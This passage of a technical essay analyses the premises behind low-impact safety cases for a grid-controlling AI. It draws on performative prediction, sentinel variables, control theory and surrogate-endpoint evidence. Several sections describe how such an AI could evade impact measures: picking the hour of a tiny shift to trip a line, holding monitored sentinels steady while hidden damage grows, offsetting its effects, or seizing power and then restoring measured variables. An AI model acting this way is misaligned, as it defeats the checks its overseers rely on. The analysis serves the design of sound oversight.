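Chance can make the response to a threshold continuous. Suppose a line trips when B + Z exceeds a limit c, where B is the flow that the AI sets and Z is random variation in demand. Z has a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The probability of a trip is Φ((B − c)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The slope of this curve is steepest at B = c, where it equals 1/(σ√(2π)). So if the AI shifts B by ε, then

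change in probability ≤ ε/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4 × ε/σ.

For ε = 0.01σ, the change is at most 0.004. On a line with a limit of 1,000 megawatts and a σ of 20 megawatts, an extra 0.2 megawatts raises the chance of a trip by at most 0.4 percentage points. The gain is now finite and decreases as noise increases.

The bound limits the absolute change in probability, so it is not very informative about rare events. If the baseline chance of a trip is one in a million, a shift of 0.1σ multiplies it by about 1.6, but the formula allows an increase of 4 percentage points. The bound also covers only a single hour. Over a year of 8,760 hours, an AI that adds 0.2 megawatts to a line at its limit could cause about 35 extra trips. An optimizer may keep lines near their limits because spare capacity costs money.

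There is evidence that people's responses to cutoffs are often smooth. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) start from the standard economic assumption that everyone knows the decision rule exactly and responds optimally. They prove that the combined response to a yes-or-no rule must then be discontinuous unless nobody responds, because people either move exactly to the cutoff or do not move. But the data they cite often show no jump. The distribution of American credit scores in a 2003 data set looks continuous, although lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for the best loans. Yelp restaurant ratings show no significant jump where the site rounds to the next half star. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore propose a "noisy response" model, in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule, and show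 that this makes the total response smooth.

New York's high school exit exams are an exception. The number of students at each score used to jump at the pass marks because teachers raised some students' grades to just above them. A grading reform in 2012 largely ended the practice, and the jumps disappeared. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that sharp discontinuities can arise when people have perfect information about a rule and perfect control over the result. Applicants for credit had neither, but an AI that runs a grid may come close to having both.

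### An AI that can see the noise

The formula assumes that the AI chooses its shift without knowing Z. But a grid AI forecasts demand as part of its job, so it may know much of what the world model treats as noise.

If the AI must act in one particular hour and may never shift the flow by more than 0.2 megawatts, this knowledge doesn't help it cause a trip. It can cause one only if the flow would have been within 0.2 megawatts of the limit without its action, and the chance of that is still at most 0.4 percent. Two changes make the knowledge dangerous.

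The first is a constraint on the average shift instead of the largest one, such as a bound on the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of flow. Suppose the flow averages exactly 1,000 megawatts and the AI may shift it by 0.2 megawatts on average. An AI that sees Z can leave the flow alone in most hours and add just enough to trip the line when the flow would otherwise fall short of the line's limit by less than about 4.5 megawatts. It does this in about 9 percent of hours, which keeps the average shift at 0.2 megawatts but raises the chance of a trip by about 9 percentage points instead of 0.4.

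The second is freedom to choose the moment. Suppose the AI can wait up to 1,000 hours, the noise is independent from hour to hour, and the flow again averages 1,000 megawatts. The chance that the flow comes within 0.2 megawatts below the limit in at least one of those hours is about 98 percent. An AI that forecasts the flow perfectly can wait for such an hour and trip the line with a single shift of 0.2 megawatts, whereas an AI that had to pick its hour in advance would succeed 0.4 percent of the time. An imperfect forecast can also help. If 1 megawatt of uncertainty remains in some hour, a shift of 0.2 megawatts can change the probability of a trip in that hour by up to 8 percentage points.

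Designers could add their own noise after the AI has chosen, so that no forecast could anticipate it. But the figure of 0.004 requires noise with a standard deviation 100 times the AI's shift. If the AI may move a region's power by 1 percent, that standard deviation would have to equal the region's entire supply.

### Messages

Many AI systems act mainly by producing text, and a grid AI might also send instructions to the control room. "Do not disconnect feeder 12" and "Do now disconnect feeder 12" differ by one letter. The edit distance, a common measure of the distance between texts, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. If the AI's message must stay within an edit distance of 1 from the baseline message, the AI can still reverse an instruction, and any lower limit allows only the baseline message itself. A distance based on meaning might separate these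 two instructions, but it would probably put "feeder 12" close to "feeder 13", even if only one of them supplies a hospital.

Edit distance satisfies the Lipschitz condition if harm has a maximum, because two different messages are always at least 1 apart. But K then has to be at least as large as the greatest harm one changed letter can do. A distance that made K small would have to group messages by their effects, which again requires a model of the people who read them.

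A different approach is to limit the length of the message. An AI that may send k bits can choose among only 2ᵏ messages. This limits how much the AI's choice can add to the danger of a fixed list, but not the harm any one message can do, since a single bit is enough to say whether to cut off a hospital. The worst message on the list is at most 2ᵏ times as likely to cause a disaster as one picked at random, because the random pick has a 1/2ᵏ chance of being the worst message. With 10 bits there are 1,024 messages, so if a random one has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster, the worst has at most about a one in a million chance.

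That is a guarantee, but someone has to examine the list to establish the one-in-a-billion figure. The factor also multiplies with each message. A hundred messages of 10 bits each allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with more than 300 digits. The calculation also assumes that readers react only to the words. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that even the news that an AI had done something could spread and affect economic policy or the development of AI.

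They propose a baseline in which another system sends a random message if the AI is off. Designers then compare worlds where the AI sent a message with worlds where the other system happened to send the same one. This blocks the AI's other routes of influence but does not constrain the content of the message, which they warn can still be very dangerous. In a variant, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if it is off, the stock is chosen at random. The AI can then raise the chance of picking the best stock from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, which is the largest increase that a choice among a thousand messages allows.

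### Predictions that change what they predict

The theory of performative prediction studies a continuity premise for deployed AI systems. A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a model by a list of parameters θ and write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Their sensitivity condition, with s for the constant they call ε, is

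W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ s × ‖θ − θ′‖,

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance. Similar models must lead to similar populations.

The condition matters most for retraining, in which the bank repeatedly fits a new model to the data produced under the last one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the distance between two models by at most sβ/γ. Here β limits how fast the slope of the loss (the measure of prediction error) changes with the data, and γ is the least curvature of the loss. If two deployed models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most s, and the slope of the loss by at most sβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most sβ/γ. If sβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model, which best fits the data it causes.

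Suppose the grid operator publishes a forecast of a region's demand, and factories use less power when the forecast is high. With squared error, β/γ is 1. If factories cut 0.5 gigawatts for every extra gigawatt in the forecast, forecasts starting at 6 gigawatts might go to 4.5, 5.25 and 4.875, and settle at 5. If they cut 1.2 gigawatts, the forecasts swing more widely each time. If demand is 4 when the forecast is 5 or more, and 6 when it is lower, the forecasts alternate between 4 and 6 forever. Perdomo and colleagues use a threshold like this to show that a stable model may not exist without such a condition.

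The condition also limits how far a stable model can be from the best possible one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that if the loss is also Lipschitz, then the model's expected loss on the data it causes is Lipschitz as well. A developer can therefore use the loss of one deployed model to bound the loss of similar models that nobody has deployed. This is the most useful consequence for a safety case, but it compares deploying one model with deploying another. A low-impact constraint compares deploying an AI with deploying none, and "off" need not correspond to any nearby setting of θ.

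Researchers have also stated the condition with other distances. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. That seems better suited to neural networks, since two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), which concerns prediction ranges with a guaranteed success rate, replaces the Wasserstein distance with total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. Total variation is the better choice when thresholds matter. Flows of 999.9 and 1,000.1 megawatts are close in Wasserstein distance, but the probability of exceeding 1,000 is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. With normal noise, the total variation between two flows that differ by ε is at most ε/(σ√(2π)), the same bound as before. The paper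 also proves an impossibility result for sensitivities of 1 or more.

Perdomo, the lead author of the 2020 paper, has since argued that the condition fails in common situations. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that school counselors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can change what happens to a student. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite data from Wisconsin public schools showing that the likelihood of graduation jumps at such a cutoff. Jagadeesan and colleagues' examples point the other way, but they involve people responding imperfectly to a rule, whereas in Wisconsin an institution applies a cutoff exactly. A safety case for a grid would have to consider both kinds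 of response, because factory managers may respond loosely to prices while relays and contracts apply exact limits.

Even a continuous response may be too strong to be useful. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) studies cases in which the world's response g is Lipschitz and a stable model is a point that g maps to itself. Farina and Perdomo report that finding such a point is PPAD-hard in general once sβ/γ exceeds 1, which means that computer scientists know of no efficient method and doubt that one exists.

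Recent results do without the condition by letting the forecaster randomize. Farina and Perdomo prove that any learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight yields a nearly stable mixture of models, however abruptly the world responds. In the threshold example, the operator could publish forecasts just above and just below 5 gigawatts equally often. Demand would then be 4 gigawatts half of the time and 6 the other half, and no single forecast would fit those data better than 5.

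Stability in this sense does not limit how much the forecasts change the world. The forecasts barely move, while demand keeps jumping by 2 gigawatts. Perdomo proves a related limitation with an example where the chance of an event is 0.01 higher than the forecast when the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 lower when it is above 0.5. Mixing forecasts of 0.5 with forecasts just above it gives almost perfect calibration, meaning that events occur as often as the forecasts imply. The average squared error is then about 0.25, while always forecasting 0 would make the event rare and give an error of 0.01.

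## The premise that large changes would show up in measured variables

The mediation and continuity premises trace the AI's influence forward, through power and prices to hospitals and factories. The sentinel premise starts from the effects and works backward. Suppose the AI runs the diesel plant beside the city, and nobody has considered the exhaust. More people with asthma call ambulances. The calls don't carry the AI's influence to anyone's lungs, so they would be useless as a boundary variable. As sentinels, they only have to change whenever something important does, just as a patient's temperature rises with many infections without causing them.

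### What still sentinels would prove

The premise is that whenever the AI changes the wider world by more than T, at least one measured variable, or sentinel, differs from its baseline by more than θ. So if every sentinel stays within θ of its baseline, the wider world changes by at most T. If the verifier has proved that the sentinels deviate by at most ε in the model, and the model is accurate to δ in both runs, this bound holds when ε + 2δ ≤ θ. The leak and the gain don't appear in this condition, so an unmodeled route doesn't invalidate the argument as long as its consequences reach a sentinel.

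Naiff and Goel propose the converse condition, under which an impact measure may include a variable nobody cares about if a significant change in it implies a significant change in something people do care about. Their example is the Moon, whose disappearance would have many knock-on effects. This condition prevents false alarms, whereas the sentinel premise has to prevent misses. The Moon would be a poor sentinel because almost any disaster on Earth would leave it in place.

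A proof also needs the model to predict the sentinels. To predict ambulance calls under the AI's schedule, the model must include the chain from exhaust to asthma to calls, which the designers hoped to avoid modeling. Without that chain, the model predicts no change in calls, and the verifier approves the schedule. The fidelity premise then fails for ambulance calls, even though the sentinel premise is true. Ambulance calls are therefore more useful for checking the effects of a running system than for proving in advance what the system will do.

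### Billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this difficulty by leaving the prediction to the AI. They would describe the world with millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that no AI could gain great power without changing some of these. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI estimates what their values would be with it on and with it off. An AI that knows about exhaust would count its effects, but the designers have to trust its estimate. They also have to leave out variables that directly reveal whether the AI is running, such as its electricity consumption.

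Two possible worlds belong to the same cell if all the variables have the same values in both, with continuous variables rounded into bins. The penalty is

R = max |P(cell | AI on) − P(cell | AI off)|,

where the maximum is over all cells. This limits how far an AI can concentrate the future. If no cell has a probability above p without the AI, then none has a probability above p + R with it, so the future must remain spread over at least 1/(p + R) cells.

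Using cells also reveals changes that no single variable shows. Suppose each of ten hospitals loses power in 1 percent of years. The failures are independent under human operators, but under the AI all ten hospitals lose power in the same years. Each hospital's failure rate is unchanged, but the chance of a year without any failure rises from about 90 to 99 percent, so R is about 0.09.

But if the AI makes a broad shift, moving the future from one set of K equally likely cells to a separate set of K equally likely cells, R is only 1/K, as in the earlier example with a million cells. Adding variables can weaken R, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein expect it to quickly make harmful loopholes harder for the AI to find, since the AI must satisfy all the constraints at once. They would be right if each variable had its own limit.

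Suppose a region's steel industry survives in 90 percent of futures without the AI and in 10 percent with it. If this is the only variable, R is 0.8. If the list also includes ten yes-or-no variables that behave like coin flips and that the AI does not affect, the number of cells rises from two to 2,048. R then falls to 0.8/1,024, or about 0.0008, although the AI does the same damage. Many of the variables that make the list diverse, such as the weather in distant cities, are close to coin flips.

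The weight μ in the AI's utility, U = u − μR, has to make up for this. Armstrong and Levinstein intended the penalty to be unbounded, but a difference between probabilities is at most 1, so this penalty is at most μ. To outweigh a task reward of 1 in the steel example, μ must exceed 1.25 with one variable and 1,280 after the coin flips are added. Each further coin flip doubles the required μ.

Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences over all cells, does not have this weakness. It is 0.8 in the steel example with or without the coin flips, and 1 for two separate sets of K cells. Splitting cells more finely never lowers it. But it can be too strict. Suppose the AI shifts each of 20 billion independent, normally distributed variables by a thousandth of its standard deviation. Together these shifts amount to 0.001 × √(20 billion), or about 141 standard deviations, so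 the total variation distance is almost exactly 1. A limit on it would forbid an AI that has no noticeable effect on any variable.

Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures falls between the two. They take a large set of utility functions, each of which scores possible worlds, and ask how much the expected score under any of them depends on whether the AI is on. If the set contained every function with values between 0 and 1, the answer would be the total variation distance. A smaller set counts only differences that change the expected score under some function in it, so the steel industry's collapse would count and most of the tiny shifts would not. They suggest that the AI or another superintelligence could choose functions likely to cover what humans care about, and that designers should add others in case something has been left out. The sentinel premise then becomes the claim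 that every important change affects the expected score under at least one function in the set. They also take the maximum over sets of background facts, which can make the measure very strict. For example, given that an election is tied, what one voter eats for breakfast can decide the result.

All these measures compare distributions, so none would detect that the AI always places a power shortfall in the district whose hospital has no backup power, unless the variables include the condition of the hospitals' generators.

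### Traces in the distant future

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose measuring how hard the AI would be to detect afterward. If nobody can tell from today's evidence whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person's impact was probably low.

To make this precise, they imagine an ideal reasoner examining the world at some later time, perhaps 50 years on, given a random fraction ρ of all the facts. The measure is the smallest ρ at which the evidence is expected to favor "the AI was on" over "the AI was off", or the reverse, by more than ten to one, a ratio they call somewhat arbitrary. An AI that had reorganized the world would leave traces everywhere, so a tiny sample would be enough to reach that ratio.

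A larger ρ means that the AI is harder to detect, so using ρ in place of R in U = u − μR would reward the AI for being conspicuous. Designers could use 1 − ρ as the penalty instead.

Changing the sign leaves a deeper problem unsolved, because the strength of the evidence can still differ greatly from the size of the harm. Suppose the AI raises the chance of a national grid collapse within 50 years from 10 to 50 percent and leaves no other trace. Learning that the grid collapsed favors "on" by five to one, and learning that it didn't favors "off" by 1.8 to one. Neither ratio reaches ten, so the AI counts as undetectable even to a reasoner who has every fact. But one reliable newspaper report that the AI was running would expose it without harming anyone. Armstrong and Levinstein would reduce that kind of exposure by sealing the AI in a box so that people outside cannot see whether it is active.

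### Small outputs and a small hidden state

Control engineers face a similar problem when they can measure only part of a machine and need to know about the rest. A system is detectable, roughly, if its hidden part cannot stay disturbed while the measurements look normal. Sontag and Wang (1997), in *Output-to-State Stability and Detectability of Nonlinear-Systems*, developed a version for systems whose responses need not be proportional to their causes. Let x(t) be the full state of the system and y(t) its measured outputs, with zero as the normal value of both. The system is output-to-state stable if

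|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(max |y(s)|),

where the maximum is over all times s up to t. The functions β and γ work as they did in incremental input-to-state stability. Once the effects of any initial disturbance have faded, small outputs guarantee a small hidden state.

The sentinel premise asks for less, since designers care about hospitals and not about the full state of the world. Ingalls, Sontag and Wang, in *Measurement to Error Stability*, give the closest formal counterpart. They separate two kinds of output, a measurement m and an error e that should stay small, and require

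|e(t)| ≤ max{β(|x(0)|, t), γ(max |m(s)|)}.

Ambulance calls could be part of m, and harm to patients part of e. A low-impact constraint compares two histories, so it needs an incremental version of such a bound. Gatke, Schiller and Müller (2026), in *Small-gain analysis of exponential incremental input/output-to-state stability*, use one that limits the difference between two state histories based on how far apart they began and how much their outputs and disturbances have differed since, with recent differences counting most.

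Proving any of this requires equations for the hidden part. Krichman, Sontag and Wang, in *Input-Output-to-State Stability*, include known inputs u and prove that the property holds exactly when a storage function V exists. V is a measure of the hidden disturbance that must obey

dV/dt ≤ −σ₁(|x|) + σ₂(|y|) + σ₃(|u|)

along every history the equations allow, where the σ functions are zero at zero and grow with their arguments. The hidden disturbance then drains away unless the outputs or inputs sustain it. They also prove that the property holds exactly when engineers can build a norm estimator. This is a procedure that calculates, from past inputs and outputs, a number that eventually bounds the size of the hidden state. A norm estimator for a region's hospitals and factories would be very valuable, but someone would first have to write down how those hospitals and factories behave in every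 state they could reach.

Gatke and colleagues check such properties with matrix inequalities, which contain the derivatives of the system's equations and must hold throughout its operating range. The calculation becomes intractable for large systems, so they test each part separately and add a small-gain condition like the one that limited the number of grid AIs. Their example is a train in which only the carriages' positions are measured. One form of the condition fails at four carriages, but another, based on storage functions, covers a train of any length. This second form works because the equations for the couplings are known and all the middle carriages are alike, neither of which is true of hospitals.

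For linear systems that a finite list of numbers can describe, output-to-state stability is equivalent to detectability. *From detectability of abstract linear systems to exponential output-to-state stability and back* (Chen, Mironchenko and Wirth, 2026) shows that this equivalence can fail for systems that need infinitely many numbers, such as those with time delays. In its counterexample, the hidden state decays exponentially whenever the outputs are exactly zero, but small nonzero outputs don't guarantee a small hidden state. So knowing that nothing bad happens when the sentinels don't change at all would not tell us what happens when they change slightly. The equivalence still holds if only a finite-dimensional part of the system is unstable.

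### Four dolphins out of 62

If nobody has the equations, designers might look for good sentinels by simulation. In *Observing network dynamics through sentinel nodes*, MacLaren, Barzel and Masuda (2024) searched for small sets of nodes whose average tracks the average of a whole network. In one network, representing the social ties of 62 dolphins, they gave each node a low and a high stable state and varied how strongly the nodes influenced each other. The average of four well-chosen nodes closely followed the network's average, including its jumps from low to high. They used about ln N sentinels for a network of N nodes, or 11 for 100,000 nodes, far fewer than the billions that Armstrong and Levinstein wanted.

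Sentinel sets chosen by simulating one model of how nodes interact did worse when the nodes followed a different model, though usually still better than random sets. MacLaren and colleagues also tested the method on brain scans of 1,003 people, with each brain divided into 300 regions, without knowing the network or its dynamics. The average error of their sentinels was only about 6 percent smaller than that of random sets.

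Tracking an average is also much easier than detecting every large change, which the sentinel premise requires. If one dolphin's state changes drastically and the others stay the same, the average moves by only 1/62 of that change, and the states of the four sentinels probably don't change at all. The measured variables could miss a hospital's loss of power in the same way.

### An AI that holds the sentinels still

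MacLaren and colleagues' simulations had no controller holding the four nodes steady, but a controller often does this to the variables it manages. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees in any weather, so the room's temperature doesn't show how cold it is outside, although the fuel bill does. The grid AI's job is to keep the frequency near 50 hertz, so frequency is a poor sentinel for trouble that the AI is compensating for.

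Suppose neglected repairs have put 10 megawatts of generating capacity out of service, and the loss grows by 10 percent a week because the remaining machines wear out faster. If the AI doesn't respond, each week's shortfall in delivered power equals the previous week's lost capacity, so a small shortfall implies a small backlog of repairs. If the AI brings in reserve plants to match the lost capacity, the shortfall stays at zero while the lost capacity grows to about 1,170 megawatts after 50 weeks. The AI can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because its job is to cover shortfalls.

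In control theory, the zero dynamics are the hidden motion that continues while an input holds the output at zero. Liberzon, Morse and Sontag, in *Output-input stability and minimum-phase nonlinear systems*, define a property that rules out such concealment. If the outputs and their rates of change are small, the hidden state and the input must eventually become small too. The repair example fails this test because the shortfall and its rate of change are zero while the reserves and the backlog grow. It passes the weaker test of Krichman and colleagues because that bound also counts the input, and anyone who logs the use of reserves can see the backlog. Designers should therefore treat the AI's own actions as sentinels, though an AI could still steady a sentinel through actions that nobody logs.

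A low-impact constraint can encourage this behavior. Naiff and Goel describe an "offsetting" problem that arises when the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted. The AI then has an incentive to reverse its effects, even if doing so causes harm. If the constraint covers only sentinels, the AI only has to return the sentinels to their baseline values.

Armstrong and Levinstein recognize that an AI powerful enough to control the world could set their variables to any values. They reply that the variables are meant to catch the AI before it begins sweeping changes, because it would have to disturb some of them while gaining that much power. Naiff and Goel's impression, which they do not prove, is that growing power undermines this approach less than it undermines measures of the AI's ability to reach particular states. A powerful agent can preserve that ability while acting drastically.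 Creating a second AI to do the work doesn't evade the variables either, because they describe the world rather than the agent.

The reply requires the variables to have dates. If the cells recorded only the state of the world in 50 years, an AI could seize power and restore every variable before then. The variables must also be hard to control together. If an AI had a 99.9 percent chance of holding each variable at its expected value, independently of the others, it would hold all of a thousand variables 37 percent of the time, and all of a million practically never. But Armstrong and Levinstein allow loose definitions, such as taking the stock exchange's closing figures to be the signal on a particular wire. An AI that controlled the network behind a million such wires could hold all the signals at their expected values at once, so a dozen instruments that share no equipment might be better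 at detecting a large change.

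## What experiments and data can show about the premises

The leak and the gain in the grid example are invented numbers, and a safety case would need measured ones. Medicine has decades of experience with the same problem. A trial that waits for patients to die is slow and expensive, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumor size. If a drug improves the surrogate, they infer that it will also improve survival, the true endpoint. The drug corresponds to the AI, the surrogate to the boundary variables, and survival to the wider world.

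### What a surrogate has to capture

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A variable is a surrogate only if a valid test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. A treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged must therefore leave survival unchanged, which is the inference behind a low-impact constraint when the deviation is zero. Prentice turned the definition into a condition on death rates. Let λ(t; S, x) be the death rate at time t among patients who received treatment x and whose surrogate has the history S. The main criterion is

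λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S).

This is screening off, with the surrogate's whole history up to time t as the record. Prentice also requires that the surrogate help predict death and that the treatment's effects on the surrogate not cancel out exactly.

His main example, breast cancer screening, shows how hard the criterion is to meet. Trials take many years if they count deaths, so he considers counting diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead. Screening must then make no difference to the death rate among women without that diagnosis, so the category has to include nearly every cancer that kills. But the same must hold among women with the diagnosis, and the broader the category, the more likely it is to include women whom early detection still helps. A grid designer who sorts each region's hours into "normal" and "short" supply has the same difficulty, because shortages may be deeper in the AI's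 short hours than in the operators'.

Whether a variable is a surrogate also depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, evidence that power and price screen off one grid controller would give little reason to think they screen off another that can also send messages to factories.

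*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of eye measurements as indicators of brain disease, calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic. Even meeting it would not settle the causal question, because the surrogate and the true endpoint may have common causes, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains. For example, the weather affects both prices and hospital admissions.

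### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so they seemed likely to save lives, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, the patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had weakened hearts, and had at least six extra beats an hour. The investigators randomized only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so the surrogate, extra beats, had already responded in every one of them.

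In the trial, 432 patients received encainide and 425 received a matching placebo, while 323 received flecainide and 318 received a matching placebo. After an average of ten months, the combined results for the two drugs were as follows.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
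| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Journal Watch called the difference highly significant, and the investigators stopped both drugs early. A third drug, moricizine, went on to a second trial. In its first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

The drugs suppressed the extra beats, which were the trial's surrogate, but more than doubled the death rate. Either they harmed patients by a route other than the extra beats, which would be a leak, or suppressing the beats was itself harmful. The trial's results were consistent with both explanations, and the investigators wrote that the mechanism remained unknown. A low-impact constraint would have allowed almost no change in the surrogate, but it would not have protected patients from a leak, since a drug can be toxic without affecting the extra beats at all.

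*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that doctors extended the trial's result, without relevant data, to heart patients quite unlike those in the trial. But *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists other treatments that showed the same pattern, including hormone therapy that improved blood lipids while heart attacks increased, and fluoride treatment that increased both bone density and fractures.

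### A paradox without any leak

A surrogate can mislead even if the treatment affects the true endpoint only through the surrogate. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) define the surrogate paradox as a case in which a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true endpoint, but the treatment has a negative effect on the true endpoint. They show that this can occur under several criteria that statisticians had proposed for surrogates.

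In an invented case, a drug suppresses extra heartbeats in 30 of 100 patients and has no effect on the other 70. Suppression is fatal for the 30, while the other 70 will die without it. On average, the drug raises suppression by 30 percentage points, and suppression raises survival by 40 points (70 saved minus 30 killed). Multiplying these averages predicts that the drug raises survival by 12 points, but it actually kills 30 patients and saves none.

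The bound on outside change still holds here because it limits the size of a change, not its direction. The largest gain for any patient is 1, so the bound allows survival to change by up to 30 points. An engineer who estimated the gain from averages would get 0.4 and expect a change of at most 12 points. Averages can therefore understate the gain by more than half, even in a randomized experiment with perfect mediation and exact measurement.

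Prentice's criterion does not rule out this sort of harm to particular people, because it compares populations. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives an example in which the criterion holds exactly but the paradox still occurs for individuals. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that exclude the paradox for average effects. Researchers can test these conditions because they involve only observed data.

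### Evidence from many trials

Health agencies now put most weight on how a surrogate has performed across many trials. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely accepted ranking of the evidence for a surrogate. Biological plausibility is the weakest evidence, and an association between the surrogate and the outcome in individual patients is stronger. The strongest is evidence from randomized trials that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome.

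That strongest kind of evidence comes close to measuring the leak and the gain. Each past trial can be plotted as a point on a chart, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on survival on the vertical axis. The slope of a line fitted through the points estimates the average gain. The line's height where the effect on the surrogate is zero estimates the average leak, and the scatter around the line shows how much treatments differ. The same chart for the grid would need a set of randomized trials, each measuring a different controller's effects on hospitals, and no such set exists.

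Researchers have found that some surrogates predict the outcome they stand in for, but many do not. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that the time patients stay free of disease predicts overall survival well after surgery for colon cancer, but that tumor shrinkage and the time until a tumor grows again failed as surrogates in most advanced solid tumors. Regulators have often approved drugs without such evidence. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites a study of American cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2012, 67 percent of which relied on a surrogate. About four and a half years later, 86 percent of the drugs approved on a surrogate either had unknown effects on survival or had failed to show a gain.

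### Two hundred experiments at Netflix

Online services can check a surrogate far more often than medicine can, because they constantly run randomized experiments, trying a change on some users and comparing them with the rest. A change that pleases users for a week may tire them within a month, so the service wants to know the long-term effect without waiting for it. It can estimate that effect with a surrogate index, which predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term ones. The estimate is right if the change affects the long-term outcome only through those short-term outcomes, which is the mediation premise again.

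Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 1,098 variants from 200 experiments with Netflix's personalization algorithms. They used data from each variant's first 14 days to predict its effect over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured 63-day effect. The two led to the same statistical conclusion (better, worse or no clear difference) about 95 percent of the time.

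That figure is less impressive than it looks. About 79 percent of the variants showed no clear effect at 63 days, so a rule that always answered "no clear effect" would have agreed that often without using any data. The index's performance on launches is more informative. It identified 65 percent of the variants that were clearly better at 63 days, which Netflix would have launched. Of the variants that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79 percent were clearly better at 63 days and none was clearly worse.

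So the usual error was to miss a real effect. For a company this is a minor problem, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53 percent more short experiments would make up for the missed improvements. In a safety case a missed effect could be a harm, and the 65 percent figure applies only to improvements. The differences between the two readings averaged about zero, but extreme differences were more common than in a normal distribution, and a bound on outside change has to cover those extremes.

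Netflix is also an easy case because the 14 days of viewing make up 22 percent of the 63-day average they predict, whereas the power delivered to a hospital isn't part of its patients' health. The Netflix experiments were also similar to each other. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), a later Netflix project, tested a new short-term measure on 123 past experiments chosen for their similarity to the future experiments where it would be used. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from several companies, lists cases where such surrogates may perform poorly, including new products, radical changes to existing ones, and rare outcomes such as booking a trip. A grid AI would be a radical change, and the outcomes that matter most in a safety case are rare.

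### Testing for a side route

An engineer with records of hours under the AI and hours under human operators might look for a leak by testing whether hospital outcomes are independent of the AI given price and power. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no general test can do this when the given variable is continuous, like a price. If a test raises a false alarm at most, say, 5 percent of the time under every distribution where independence holds, it also detects any real dependence at most 5 percent of the time, however much data it has.

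An exact price has unlimited decimal places in which information can hide. Suppose hospitals fill up more often under the AI at what looks like the same price. The far decimal places could contain a code that reveals whether the AI is on and how the hospital will fare. The exact price would then explain everything, and independence would hold. Without knowing the code, nobody can distinguish its digits from noise in a limited set of records, so a test that must never wrongly reject independence in such a case can't detect a real leak either.

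The result has two exceptions. If the price takes only a few values, an engineer can test for independence separately at each one. She can reduce prices to a few values by sorting them into bands, but then an AI that keeps prices near the top of each band would appear to have a side route even if it acts only through price. She can also test for independence if she knows how likely the AI is to be on at each price. Switching the AI on and off by coin flip does not tell her this, because the AI itself moves the price. She would have to get these probabilities from the world model, so the test of mediation would depend on the fidelity premise.

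For other cases, Shah and Peters propose a test that needs milder assumptions. The engineer uses the price to predict both the hospital outcome and whether the AI is on, then checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. The test's false alarm rate is reliable in large samples if both predictions become accurate fast enough as the data grow. However, the test measures an average, so it can miss effects that cancel out, as when the AI fills hospitals at high prices and empties them at low ones.

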